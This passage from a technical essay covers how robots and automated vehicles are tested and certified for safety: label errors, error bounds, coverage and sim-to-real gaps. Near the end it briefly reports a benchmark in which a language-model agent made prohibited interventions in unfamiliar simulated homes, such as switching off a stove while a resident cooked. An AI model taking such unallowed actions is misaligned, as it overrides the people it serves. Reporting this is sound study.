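With $e$ = 1% and $\rho$ = 0.60, the reference errs in about 60% of the cases in which the robot errs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If every failed trial began with a robot error, and the reference missed the failure whenever it erred too, the robot's limit would be about 0.25%.

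Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the correlation to zero through training, but the networks became less accurate. Imitating different sensors with up to five two-dimensional views of three-dimensional digits worked better. This lowered the correlation, though not enough to deliver the savings that independent systems would bring. These are toy problems, and a camera and a laser scanner differ more than two views of a digit. The value of 0.60 may therefore be too high for a real vehicle, but the experiments show that networks trained separately cannot be assumed to make independent errors.

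### Label errors in driving datasets

Human labels are the usual reference for public datasets, and researchers have begun to audit them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. Most of those datasets have one label per image or text. In driving data, one image may contain dozens of objects, and the typical error is an object with no label.

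Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, checked a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft that a leading commercial vendor had labelled. They found errors in 32 of its 46 validation scenes, including unlabelled moving cars within 20 m of the vehicle. In one 15-second scene from their own organisation's data, 24 objects were never labelled. In another example, the vendor and an internal audit both missed a motorcycle that passed close to the vehicle and was visible for less than a second. The team found it only with software that searches for consistent detections without a label.

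Several audits have checked the labels in KITTI, a street-scene dataset from 2012 that is still widely used. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found that at least 18% of its pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a manual correction of 97 KITTI images. The correction removed 41 of the 566 original boxes and added 430, nearly all around cars that were distant, half hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

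The largest audit is *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026). Crowds of annotators relabeled four datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object, and experts then searched the images for anything still missing. In two street-scene datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, the original labels omitted 41.5% and 11.1% of visible objects. The new labels still omitted 11.6% and 3.8%, so they are a better reference but not ground truth.

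The 41.5% figure exaggerates the danger because it includes objects in regions that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care" and deliberately left unlabelled. A stricter count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with high agreement, puts the missing objects at 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. These lower figures are more relevant to an emergency brake, although the motorcycle shows that labellers can miss nearby objects too. None of these percentages is a value for $m$, since they are shares of all objects. The unlabelled share may be much higher among objects that the tested software overlooks, because small and half-hidden objects are hard for both software and labellers.

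The choice of labels can also change which system looks best. On KITTI's original labels, RT-DETR, a detector trained on this dataset, scored 78.5 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that combines missed objects with false detections. On the new labels it scored 27.3. Part of this fall may reflect the old labelling rules, which RT-DETR had learned in training, rather than poor detection. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its "false" detections were real objects that the original labels left out. It moved from fourth place to first among six detectors. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stay largely stable, which holds for the other three datasets.

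Software can help find label errors, but it misses many. In the 2026 audit, the best method found 62% of the real errors in KITTI and 44% of those in Cityscapes. That method depends on a detector to propose missing objects, so an object that both the labeller and the detector overlooked stays unlabelled. Thorough manual work is slow. For the 2025 study of pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues report about 104 seconds of annotators' time to draw each box and another 125 to check what was in it.

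### Checking the reference

Re-measuring a random sample of trials works well for distances. The testers could repeat 99 measurements with a more accurate instrument, such as a surveying laser, and note how far the motion-capture system was off each time. If the laser's error is negligible, conformal prediction gives a probability of at least 99% that the next error will be no larger than the largest of the 99. The testers can then use that largest error as the allowance on the clearance.

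A random sample is almost useless for finding missed failures, because there are so few. With a true failure rate of 0.05% and $m$ = 20%, the campaign of 3,000 trials would contain 0.3 missed failures on average. A random sample of 300 of those trials would have about a 3% chance of including one.

The testers can create failures instead. They steer the robot by remote control to within 0.5 m of a dummy and check whether the reference registers the failure. If it registers all of 14 staged failures, $m$ is below 20% with 95% confidence. To show that $m$ is below 1%, it must register all of 299. The limit on $m$ and the limit from the clean record each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. However, the staged failures must resemble the real ones, because 14 upright dummies in even light provide no evidence about a person bending down in front of a bright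 window.

Because of shared blind spots, the reference data needs a second source that fails for different reasons. Piazzoni and colleagues cite a study that used drones to record vehicles' actual positions and compared them with the output of a laser-based perception system. In the hall, a pressure-sensitive floor would detect a person in glare, but not an outstretched arm. If two sources each miss 20% of failures and their errors are independent, both miss the same failure only 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.60, this rises to 13.6%, so the second source helps far less.

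Conformal bounds on perception error can also allow for an imperfect reference. In the earlier example, 99 measured errors gave a limit of 12 cm on the robot's next error in locating a person, with 95% probability. If the reference is never wrong by more than 5 cm, the true error is at most 17 cm with the same probability. If the reference is within 5 cm in only 99% of measurements, the guaranteed probability drops to 94%. Random noise in the reference usually makes measured errors larger, so the uncorrected 12 cm limit would often be safe. It becomes unsafe when the reference tends to be wrong in the same direction as the robot, as with the bent camera mount.

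For classes such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", where there is no distance to add, conformal prediction produces a set of possible classes that contains the recorded label with, say, 95% probability. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the set contains the true class with probability at least $95\% - \eta$. Penquitt and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of KITTI's original labels have the wrong class, which would reduce the guarantee to 91.6%.

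### Estimating reliability without a reference

For road vehicles, labelling enough data may be infeasible. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving directly that a car's perception is safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled images, even under their most favourable assumptions, at a cost of 1.16 trillion euros. That is about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

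An alternative is to compare a vehicle's sensors with one another. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on assuring the perception of automated vehicles, outline a statistical method that estimates sensor error rates in this way. The principle is easiest to see with three sensors whose errors are independent. Let $n_{BC}$ be the number of people whom sensors B and C both report, and $n_{ABC}$ the number whom all three report. Leaving ghost objects aside, sensor A's detection rate is approximately

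$$\frac{n_{ABC}}{n_{BC}}.$$

If B and C agree on 900 people and A reports 891 of them, A detects 99%. Nobody had to label anything.

The calculation overestimates detection rates when all three sensors miss the same people. Suppose 1,000 people cross the road and 50 of them wear clothing that none of the sensors can pick up. If sensor A detects 99% of the other 950, it detects 94% of all 1,000, but the formula gives 99% because the sensors don't disagree about the 50 people they all miss.

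Even a weak correlation between sensor failures matters when failure rates are low. In an example from Hoss and colleagues, two independent sensors that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together about once in 100 million hours. If the failures had a correlation of just 0.01, the sensors would fail together about once in a million hours. Berk and colleagues include such a correlation in their model but describe measuring it between different types of sensor as an unsolved problem.

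In 2021, Hoss and colleagues knew of no published application to real vehicle data. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) then proposed a procedure for field tests. Such methods could use the very high mileage of ordinary fleets, but testers would still need an outside reference for part of it to find the errors that all the sensors share.

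### When a known error is enough

Testers can often use a flawed reference if they know its flaws. When they measure clearance, they need an upper limit on the measurement error and a robot that keeps a margin larger than that limit. When they record only pass or fail, a reference that misses half of all failures only doubles the number of trials they need, as long as tests with staged failures have shown that it misses no more than half of any kind of failure the certificate is meant to cover.

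False alarms mainly add reviewing time, which becomes serious when the target failure rate is very low. Supporting a limit of one failure in ten million crossings takes 30 million trials without a failure. If the reference wrongly flags 1% of those trials, someone must review 300,000 recordings, which takes 5,000 hours at one minute each. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the review takes 50 hours.

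An allowance for error cannot compensate for a reference that misses people in the same conditions as the robot does. In those conditions, the testers need a source that is almost never wrong about whether somebody was there. This might be the pressure-sensitive floor for glare and an overhead camera for people behind a parked bed. If the testers have no such source for a condition, they should exclude it from the certificate. For glare, this would mean that the delivery robot's certificate does not cover corridors with direct sun.

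## Can a certificate cover untested cases inside the tested range?

Even with perfect reference data, the delivery robot's 0.1% limit is an average over all the crossings in the stated mix, so the robot could meet it and still fail every time in some block of conditions. Suppose the testers describe each crossing by the person's walking speed, the angle of approach and the distance at which the person comes into view, and spread all three evenly over their ranges. A block that covers a tenth of each range, such as speeds from 1.05 to 1.15 m/s combined with a tenth of the angles and a tenth of the distances, contains one crossing in a thousand. If the robot failed throughout that block, there would still be a 5% chance that none of 3,000 random trials fell within it.

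A claim that every crossing in the range is safe therefore needs something besides random trials. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes two kinds of check. Testers can run the system from random starting states and bound the share that are unsafe, or they can check a safety condition at individual points and bound how much it can change between those points.

### Coverage from a sensitivity limit

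Scale every test parameter from 0 to 1, and let $c(x)$ be the robot's margin in a crossing with parameters $x$, meaning the distance by which it clears the required 0.5 m. The testers assume that for any two crossings

$$|c(x)-c(x')| \le L \cdot \max_i |x_i - x'_i|.$$

The number $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, is the most the margin can change per unit change in the parameter. A trial with margin $r$ therefore certifies every crossing whose parameter is within $r/L$ of the trial's, because the margin cannot fall to zero over a shorter distance.

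With a margin of 0.2 m and $L$ = 2 m, each trial covers 0.1 on either side of its own value. Five trials, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, cover the whole range of one parameter. With more parameters, the testers need five values of each in every combination:

| Parameters | Trials if $L$ = 2 m | Trials if $L$ = 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1 million |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 10 billion |

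At one minute per trial, six parameters take 11 days and ten take almost 19 years.

These numbers are optimistic for a real robot. If the reference data can be wrong by 0.05 m, only 0.15 m of the margin is usable, and six parameters need 117,649 trials. In the table, $L$ also limits the joint effect of all parameters. If each of the six could change the margin by 2 m on its own, and the effects added up, $L$ would be 12 m and testers would need 729 million trials. The margin must also depend only on the listed parameters. If two crossings with the same speed, angle and distance can turn out differently, one good result does not certify even the point tested.

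The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that trials on a regular grid give a guarantee that needs no confidence level, because the grid leaves no gaps. Random trials may leave gaps by chance, so their guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level.

### When the limit is only an estimate

Engineers could derive $L$ from the equations of motion and the decision rule, but both are unknown for a black box. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* that methods for extending samples to a whole range typically need such a constant, which is unknown in a general black-box setting.

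The testers can estimate $L$ from the steepest change between neighbouring trials, but the true value may be higher, because the margin may change faster somewhere between them. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) starts from similar estimates, so its guarantee depends on their accuracy. The number of samples it needs also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If the testers estimate $L$ as 2 m but it is 4 m, their five trials guarantee only half the range of one parameter. With six parameters, the 15,625 trials guarantee only 1/64 of the combined range, or about 1.6%.

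Some decision rules have no finite $L$. The robot might pass in front of slow walkers and behind fast ones. At the walking speed where it switches, a tiny change in the person's pace changes the whole manoeuvre, and the clearance can jump. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), which studies models of the world written as program code, reports this problem for a system with a sudden "reset" mode. Its coverage certificate was sound for smooth behaviour with $L$ up to 5.77, but could not apply to the reset, which was the dangerous part. Also, only 1.9% of the queries from the planning program that used the model fell in the certified region.

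For a robot with a few parameters and a simple braking rule, a generous $L$ based on its top speed and braking distance may be defensible. It is much harder to defend for a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands.

### One-step certificates from samples

A barrier certificate assigns a score $h$ to every state of the system. In its basic form, $h$ is zero or higher in the safe states and negative everywhere else. Engineers then prove that, whatever the disturbance,

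$$h(\text{next state}) \ge \gamma\, h(\text{current state}),$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A score that starts at zero or above can then never become negative, so the system stays safe for ever. The proof normally needs the equations of motion. Wu and colleagues replace them with samples, in four steps:

1. The testers fix a set of safe states, such as speeds between 20 and 60 km/h, and draw $N$ states from it at random.
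2. They start the system in each state, let it run for one time step and record where it ends up. They do not have to measure the disturbances.
3. They choose a formula for $h$ with $m$ adjustable coefficients that is never negative inside the set and always −1 outside it.
4. An optimisation program looks for coefficients that satisfy the inequality on all $N$ recorded steps. If it finds them, the procedure issues the certificate.

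The required number of steps is

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha_1\alpha_2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m + 1\right).$$

With confidence $1-\delta$, a fraction of at least $1-\alpha_1$ of the safe states then have a probability of at least $1-\alpha_2$ of leading to another safe state. The guarantee requires that testers can start the system anywhere in the safe set and observe its full state, and that disturbances are independent from one step to the next. These conditions are much easier to meet in a simulator than on a ward.

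For a system with two state variables, Wu and colleagues used 15,053 steps to certify 95% of states at a probability of 95% per step, with 99.9999% confidence. In a test with no failures, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many trials, whereas making the upper limit on the failure rate a thousand times lower takes a thousand times as many.

This version of the method issues a certificate exactly when every sampled step stayed in the safe set. A score of zero throughout the set satisfies the inequality if they all did, and no score satisfies it if any step left. The binomial bound for failure-free trials would support the same guarantee with about 5,520 steps. The method's sample sizes depend on $m$, which doubled with each extra state variable in these experiments, although Wu and colleagues describe the sizes as independent of the system's dimension. A system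 with seven variables required 114,253 steps.

Another version bounds the probability of staying safe at the next step separately for each state. The score is at least zero in the safe set and exactly 1 outside it, and the testers limit its average rise per step to $\lambda$. From state $x$, the probability of staying safe at the next step is at least $1-\lambda-h(x)$. To estimate the averages, the testers must restart the system many times from the same state. The two-variable example used 3,764 states with 1,357 repetitions each, or about 5.1 million steps.

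Wu and colleagues tried the methods on two tasks in the CARLA simulator. In the first, a conventional controller had to keep a car's speed between 20 and 60 km/h. The basic method certified the controller at the 95% levels above, and the version with individual probabilities put the chance of staying in range at about 98% per step. The car stayed in range in all 1,000 simulated drives. In the second, harder task, a policy trained by reinforcement learning had to follow a car whose speed varied at random, keeping a gap of 5 to 15 m and a speed difference of at most 20 km/h. The basic method could not certify the policy even when the testers allowed half the states to be bad and half the steps from each state to fail. The version with individual probabilities still produced a bound, but it averaged about 84% per step, which is far too low for driving.

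### From one step to a whole mission

Wu and colleagues propose applying the one-step guarantee again at each step during operation. The probabilities multiply, however. A robot that stays safe with probability 99.9% at every step, independently of what happened before, gets through 1,000 steps with probability

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

At ten steps per second, that is less than two minutes of driving. If each step has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance of staying safe drops below one half after 14 steps.

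Even this calculation assumes that the guarantee holds in every state the robot reaches, but the certificate covers only a share of states. Wu and colleagues measure that share by volume, but a controller visits some states more often than others. For example, a controller that keeps a car 6 m behind the one ahead spends nearly all its time in a thin slice of the 5 to 15 m range. If that slice is in the uncertified 5%, the guarantee is still formally correct but does not apply for nearly all of the car's driving time.

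To complete a 1,000-step mission with probability 99.9%, a robot can fail on only about one step in a million. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence would take three million independent steps without a failure. The testers could instead run 3,000 complete missions, which is the same number of steps. If none failed, the result would put an upper bound on the mission's failure rate directly, without calculating it from the per-step rate. Testing single steps is useful mainly when a complete mission is too long or too dangerous to run.

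Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *LUCID*, certify several steps at once. Their score $B$ is never negative. It is at most $\eta$ in all starting states, at least 1 in all unsafe states, and rises by no more than $c$ per step on average. After $T$ steps its average is at most $\eta + cT$, and since an unsafe state scores 1 or more,

$$\Pr(\text{safe for } T \text{ steps}) \ge 1 - (\eta + cT).$$

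The LUCID software estimates the average rise in the score from 1,000 recorded steps, giving more weight to those that began near the state in question. It builds the score from a few sine and cosine waves. The fastest wave limits how quickly the score can change between points, so checking the conditions on a fine enough grid is sufficient to show that they hold everywhere.

In a simple one-variable system, LUCID certified a 93% chance of staying safe for 15 steps. In three harder problems, each lasting five steps, it certified 63% and 52% for two nonlinear systems and 54% for an overtaking car controlled by a neural network. The car's certificate took 94 minutes to compute. Ordinary simulation of the benchmarks from selected starting states gave safety probabilities of roughly 95% to 100%. Part of this difference arises because the certificate must cover every starting state at once. The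 bound also falls by $c$ with each step, so even in the one-variable system it would reach zero after about 240 steps.

For the two nonlinear systems, Casablanca and colleagues certified only the model that LUCID had fitted to the 1,000 steps. A guarantee for the system itself must also allow for the model's error. To decide how much error to allow for, the testers must assume something about how smoothly the real system behaves, which is the problem of the unknown $L$ in another form.

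### Mapping the safe region

Operators cannot learn from a failure rate which conditions to avoid, so Weng and colleagues look for an "almost safe set", a region that the system hardly ever leaves once inside. They divide the range into small boxes and start runs from randomly chosen ones. If a run ends in a collision, the procedure removes its starting box and any others known to lead to it. If a safe run reaches a new box, the procedure adds it. The procedure stops after enough consecutive runs without a change, and the formula for failure-free trials gives the number required. After 2,302 such runs, the testers have 90% confidence that at most one in a thousand of the box centres leads out of the region.

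Weng and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots with a collision-avoidance system that already had a theoretical safe region. The measured safe region was smaller than the theoretical one when the robots were heading towards each other, because the theory assumed continuous control and the software acted only every 0.1 seconds. After an average of 5,250 runs, the map implied a collision rate of 1.08%, compared with 1.09% from 50,000 runs of ordinary random testing.

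The map's claim is still about a share of cases, not every case. Filling the range would take 250,000 boxes of the final size, so 5,250 runs could start in only about 2% of them, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The 90% confidence is also slightly too high, because it applies to a single series of runs without failure in a region fixed in advance, while the procedure changes the region after a failure and tries again.

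### Searching for failures

Falsification is a search for a run that violates the safety property. The search program changes the starting conditions and the behaviour of other actors, keeps the changes that bring the system closer to failure, and tries again. In adaptive stress testing, the program uses reinforcement learning to find disturbances that lead to a failure, with a higher reward for more likely disturbances. For the delivery robot, it might learn to send one person across the robot's path just as another steps out of a doorway.

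One failure disproves the claim that every run is safe and shows the engineers what to repair. It does not establish how often such a failure would happen, because forty collisions found by a search may all come from a situation that arises once in ten years.

If a search finds no collision in 10,000 runs, the $3/n$ rule does not apply. The program chose each run for its likely danger, using the results so far, so the runs are neither independent nor representative of the stated mix. The search establishes only that those 10,000 runs were safe or, if the testers also have a sensitivity limit, that the neighbourhoods around them are safe too.

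Testers can check the search by planting faults in the robot's software and counting how many the search finds, much as they use staged failures to check the reference data. This makes a search that finds no faults in the real software more informative, but only about faults that resemble the planted ones.

### Estimating rare failure rates

Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous cases, but keeps the link to the stated mix. Each failure receives a weight that corrects for how much more often the testers staged that kind of case:

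$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{stated}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{test}}(x_i)}\,F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. Imagine that in one crossing out of 1,000 a person steps out from behind a parked bed. The testers stage this in 1,500 of their 3,000 trials, and the robot fails 30 times, all of them in staged cases. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 0.002%. An ordinary campaign of 3,000 trials would have included about three such crossings and probably no failure.

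*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the failure probability for weighted trials like these. The Norwegian assurance company DNV explains the procedure in its article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Testers first fit a statistical model to a few trials to estimate where the border between safe and unsafe conditions lies. They then draw some trials from near that border and the rest from the ordinary mix, in case the model is wrong. In simulations of a car with adaptive cruise control and of a quadrotor drone, this gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing.

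In the hospital example, only 1,500 ordinary trials remain, from crossings without a parked bed. With no failures among them, the failure rate there could still be as high as 0.2%, which is twice the limit from the original campaign and a hundred times the estimate of 0.002%. Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed to measure known dangers, but not the number needed to rule out unknown ones. The weights must also use the correct frequencies. If people step out from behind beds in one crossing out of 100, the estimate rises tenfold. DNV adds that the simulator must represent the real system well enough.

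Feng and colleagues applied these ideas to a real car in a 2023 study in *Nature*. They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, showed them to an automated car driving on physical test tracks, and weighted the results to correct for the added danger. They reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, meaning that the estimated crash rate settled that much sooner. The speed-up depends on the trained vehicles finding the situations in which the car crashes.

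### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, thinks the industry lacks a scientific method for proving that driverless taxis are safe. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Xiao, 2026), he said that citing ten or eleven billion accident-free simulated miles as proof makes no technical sense. He considers such miles meaningless unless the company relates them to real driving and states the weather, roads and vehicle configuration. More fundamentally, he objects that self-driving vehicles have no coverage criterion, a rule for deciding whether the tests have covered every possible dangerous situation. He says conventional software has a mature theory of such criteria.

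Sifakis advises the ride-hailing company CaoCao Mobility, which is developing driverless taxis and promotes the step-by-step verification he favours, so he has an interest in the matter. He also slightly overstates the case for conventional software. Its usual test criteria measure which parts of a program the tests have run, such as whether they took every branch, and a program can meet them and still contain a dangerous fault. But they do give testers a definite stopping point, and a neural network has no branches that correspond to traffic situations.

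A sensitivity limit would supply the missing coverage criterion, since testing is complete when every point in the range is close enough to a successful trial. This works when there are few parameters and the value of $L$ is justified, but city traffic hardly meets those conditions. Random trials need no coverage criterion because they bound the average failure rate without covering every case. Sifakis goes too far if he means that no scientific claim about safety is possible without a coverage criterion, though he is right about claims that every situation is safe. Neither approach helps with a danger missing from the testers' list of parameters.

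He proposes that engineers verify each kind of manoeuvre separately, then verify the combinations, which are harder. By his count, a self-driving car performs about 15 kinds. In the sensitivity calculation, with six parameters per manoeuvre and $L$ = 2 m, testing all 15 separately takes about 234,000 trials. Two manoeuvres in succession have twelve parameters, so testing just one pair takes 244 million. Engineers could avoid most of the trials for combinations by showing that each manoeuvre always ends in a state from which the next one is certified to start. For a lane change followed by an exit, they would have to prove that the car always completes the lane change at a speed and distance within the tested range for the exit.

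## What changes when the system leaves the laboratory?

Even a complete set of verified manoeuvres would describe a car on a test track or in a simulator, and the car will then drive on public roads. Let $P(x)$ be the share of runs that take place in condition $x$, and $F(x)$ the probability that the system fails in that condition. The overall failure probability is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x).$$

Laboratory trials bound $p$ for the laboratory's own $P$ and $F$, and both can change in deployment. $P$ changes when the mix of conditions changes, and $F$ changes when a factor that the testers never listed as a condition, such as the grip of the floor, is different.

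### Six kinds of change

The mildest change affects only how often known conditions occur. Suppose the delivery robot comes too close to someone in 0.01% of crossings with one person and in 0.5% of crossings with three. If three people crossed in 10% of the hall's trials and one person in the rest, the robot's failure probability there is 0.059%. On a ward where 60% of crossings involve three people and the rest involve one, it is 0.304%, about three times the certified limit, even though the robot perceives, decides and brakes exactly as it did in the hall.

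New conditions are those that were absent from the test mix. Suppose the robot's perception software was trained to recognise people from walking volunteers, and it now encounters a patient in a wheelchair. It draws a box around the patient's upper body but misses the feet, which extend half a metre beyond the box. The decision software keeps the robot 0.7 m from the box, as it should, so the robot passes 0.2 m from the patient's feet.

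The robot's sensing can change even when the scene stays the same. It detects an approaching person from 4 m away in the bright hall, but from only 2 m away in a dim corridor. If the robot is driving at 1 m/s and brakes evenly to a stop in one second, it travels another 0.5 m while the person walks 1.5 m. They end up 2 m apart in the hall, but they touch in the corridor.

The effect of a correct command depends on physical dynamics. On a dry floor, the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and stops from 1 m/s within 0.25 m, so it starts braking 0.85 m from a standing person to stop 0.6 m away. On a freshly mopped floor with half the grip, it takes 0.5 m to stop and ends up only 0.35 m from the person. The robot violates the 0.5 m rule even though its cameras and decision software work correctly.

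People change how they act around the robot as they learn how it behaves. Volunteers in the test hall walk at the pace the testers ask for. After a month on the ward, nurses know that the robot always gives way, so they step out closer in front of it. The robot then has less room to brake, and each successful stop encourages them to step out even closer.

The system itself also changes. Worn wheels lengthen the stopping distance, much as a wet floor does. If a trolley knocks the camera mount by one degree, a person 3 m away appears 5 cm to one side. A software update can have a larger effect. Suppose engineers reduce unnecessary stops by making the robot wait for 0.2 seconds of consistent detections before it brakes. If the robot and a person are approaching each other at 2.5 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by an extra half metre before braking starts. The robot looks the same to everyone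 on the ward, but its certificate names the old software release and so does not cover the update.

### How a small error grows

A perception error can move the robot into a position where its next error is larger. Suppose the robot drives along a corridor at a distance $d$ to the left of the centre line. Its software underestimates this distance by $\epsilon_0 + kd$, a fixed error of $\epsilon_0$ = 2 cm plus a part that grows as the robot strays. Ten times a second, the robot steers back by half the distance it perceives:

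$$d_{\text{next}} = d - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d - \epsilon_0 - kd).$$

If $k$ is below 1, the robot settles at $\epsilon_0/(1-k)$ from the centre, which is 2 cm for $k$ = 0 and 4 cm for $k$ = 0.5. If $k$ is 1.2, perhaps because glass walls cause larger sensor errors from close up, the corrections are too small or even point the wrong way. A robot that starts on the centre line is 16 cm off after one second and 57 cm after two.

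The measured error is 2 cm in all of these cases on recordings made from the centre line, because $d$ is zero there. Only a test of the whole loop in a place with such walls would show the difference.

Engineers can train a system to recover from its own errors by including examples of recovery in the training data, but many robot policies still recover badly. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms, describes policies that failed to line up a key with a lock and then carried on with the insertion anyway. Policies can also fail when the scene changes partway through a run. In the simulated tasks of *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), such changes reduced the success rate of one policy, Cosmos-Policy, from 77.4% to 59.3%. SmolVLA had the smallest overall drop, but only because its success rate was already low. It succeeded in 26.1% of the unchanged runs, and 56.1% of those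 successes became failures when the scene changed.

### One small car in two rooms

A difference between simulator and reality can mislead testers in two ways. The simulator can fail to expose a real failure, or it can produce a failure that never occurs in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, calls the first false confidence and the second a false alarm.

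Both occurred in one experiment with a small model car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove the car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the scenarios in a simulated copy. They tested a modular driving system, which found obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them, and an end-to-end system, which steered directly from camera images. They also tried mixed reality, in which the physical car drives while a computer adds virtual obstacles to its real sensor data.

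On an easy course, every run succeeded in every setting. The other courses gave these failures:

| Driving system and course | Simulator | Mixed reality | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

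With so few runs, chance could explain the difference in the first row, but it is unlikely to explain the one in the second. If simulated and physical runs were equally likely to fail, all the failures would occur in just one of the two groups in about one in thirteen comparisons like the first and fewer than one in a hundred like the second.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed its perception software and supplied the true positions of the obstacles. The physical car then completed all eight runs. The problem had not shown up in simulation because the simulated depth sensor was better than the real one.

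The simulated car also moved differently. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled 30% further than the physical car. The radius of its left turns was 0.81 m smaller than the real 1.79 m, while its right turns were only 0.16 m too tight. The team suspects that the simulation was calibrated on right turns. In these scenarios, the differences in movement mattered less than those in perception, but this may not hold for a heavy vehicle on a wet road.

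The last row of the table most closely matches a system leaving its laboratory. The end-to-end network had learned from 50 laps in one room, where the physical car passed all ten runs, five on each course. In a second room, with a different floor colour, narrower lane markings and a cluttered background, the car left the track in all three runs. The ten passes support an upper limit of 26% on the failure probability at 95% confidence, but only for the first room.

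Both rooms were still laboratories. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car, and the modular system got its position from them, even in the physical runs. A car on a public road would have to estimate its own position, with errors that this experiment left out.

### Unfamiliar scenes in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can change one thing at a time, which is hard to do on a road. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair contains a standard scenario. The other has the same road, starting positions and traffic, but includes something unfamiliar, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian, or a lorry blocking both lanes.

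Seven learned driving models completed fewer of the unfamiliar routes, with an average drop in success of 22.8%. This is a relative figure. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test another driving model, gives the formula as

$$100 \times \frac{M_{\text{unfamiliar}} - M_{\text{familiar}}}{M_{\text{familiar}}},$$

where $M$ is the score. For example, the model SimLingo fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, which is a drop of 24.3 percentage points but 30.6% in relative terms. The average fall across the seven models was about 15 percentage points.

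The 22.8% compares one set of simulated routes with another, so it does not measure the gap between simulation and real roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation and regard robustness there as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. Nearly all the unfamiliar routes were solvable, since a rule-based program completed 95.3% of them. That program had access to the simulator's exact data, and the team had extended it to handle the new scenarios.

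The size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. The four strongest models were compared on a score that combines driving quality and success. Where the cars had to slow down for something that looked unusual, the score fell by 7.2% on average. Where they needed a manoeuvre that is rare in CARLA, such as waiting behind a complete blockage, it fell by 53.6%. In the most extreme case, a wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, all four models dropped from around 100 to zero, including one with a laser scanner, which measures distance and should detect a wall whatever is printed on it.

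Better perception would not have prevented all of these failures. One of the four models, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, yet its score fell by 69.5% on completely blocked roads, the largest drop of the four. It avoided construction sites perfectly when they had traffic cones, but its score fell from 100 to 0 when the team removed the cones and left the large warning sign. Correct obstacle positions did remove every failure in the tests with the small car. Testers therefore cannot assume that a system will be safe in new conditions just because it perceives them correctly.

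New surroundings can also bring out unsafe behaviour that never appeared in the original tests. *HomeLoop* (2026) tests software agents that control a household robot and the devices in a simulated home. Gemma, an open language model from Google, completed 60.3% of a set of tasks in the main test house and 42.0% of the same tasks across ten other homes. In the main house, Gemma never made an intervention that the rules prohibit, but in the other homes it did so in 15 of 174 episodes. In the task where a resident is cooking, which ran in eight of the other homes, Gemma switched off the stove in seven.

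### Robots in greenhouses and orchards

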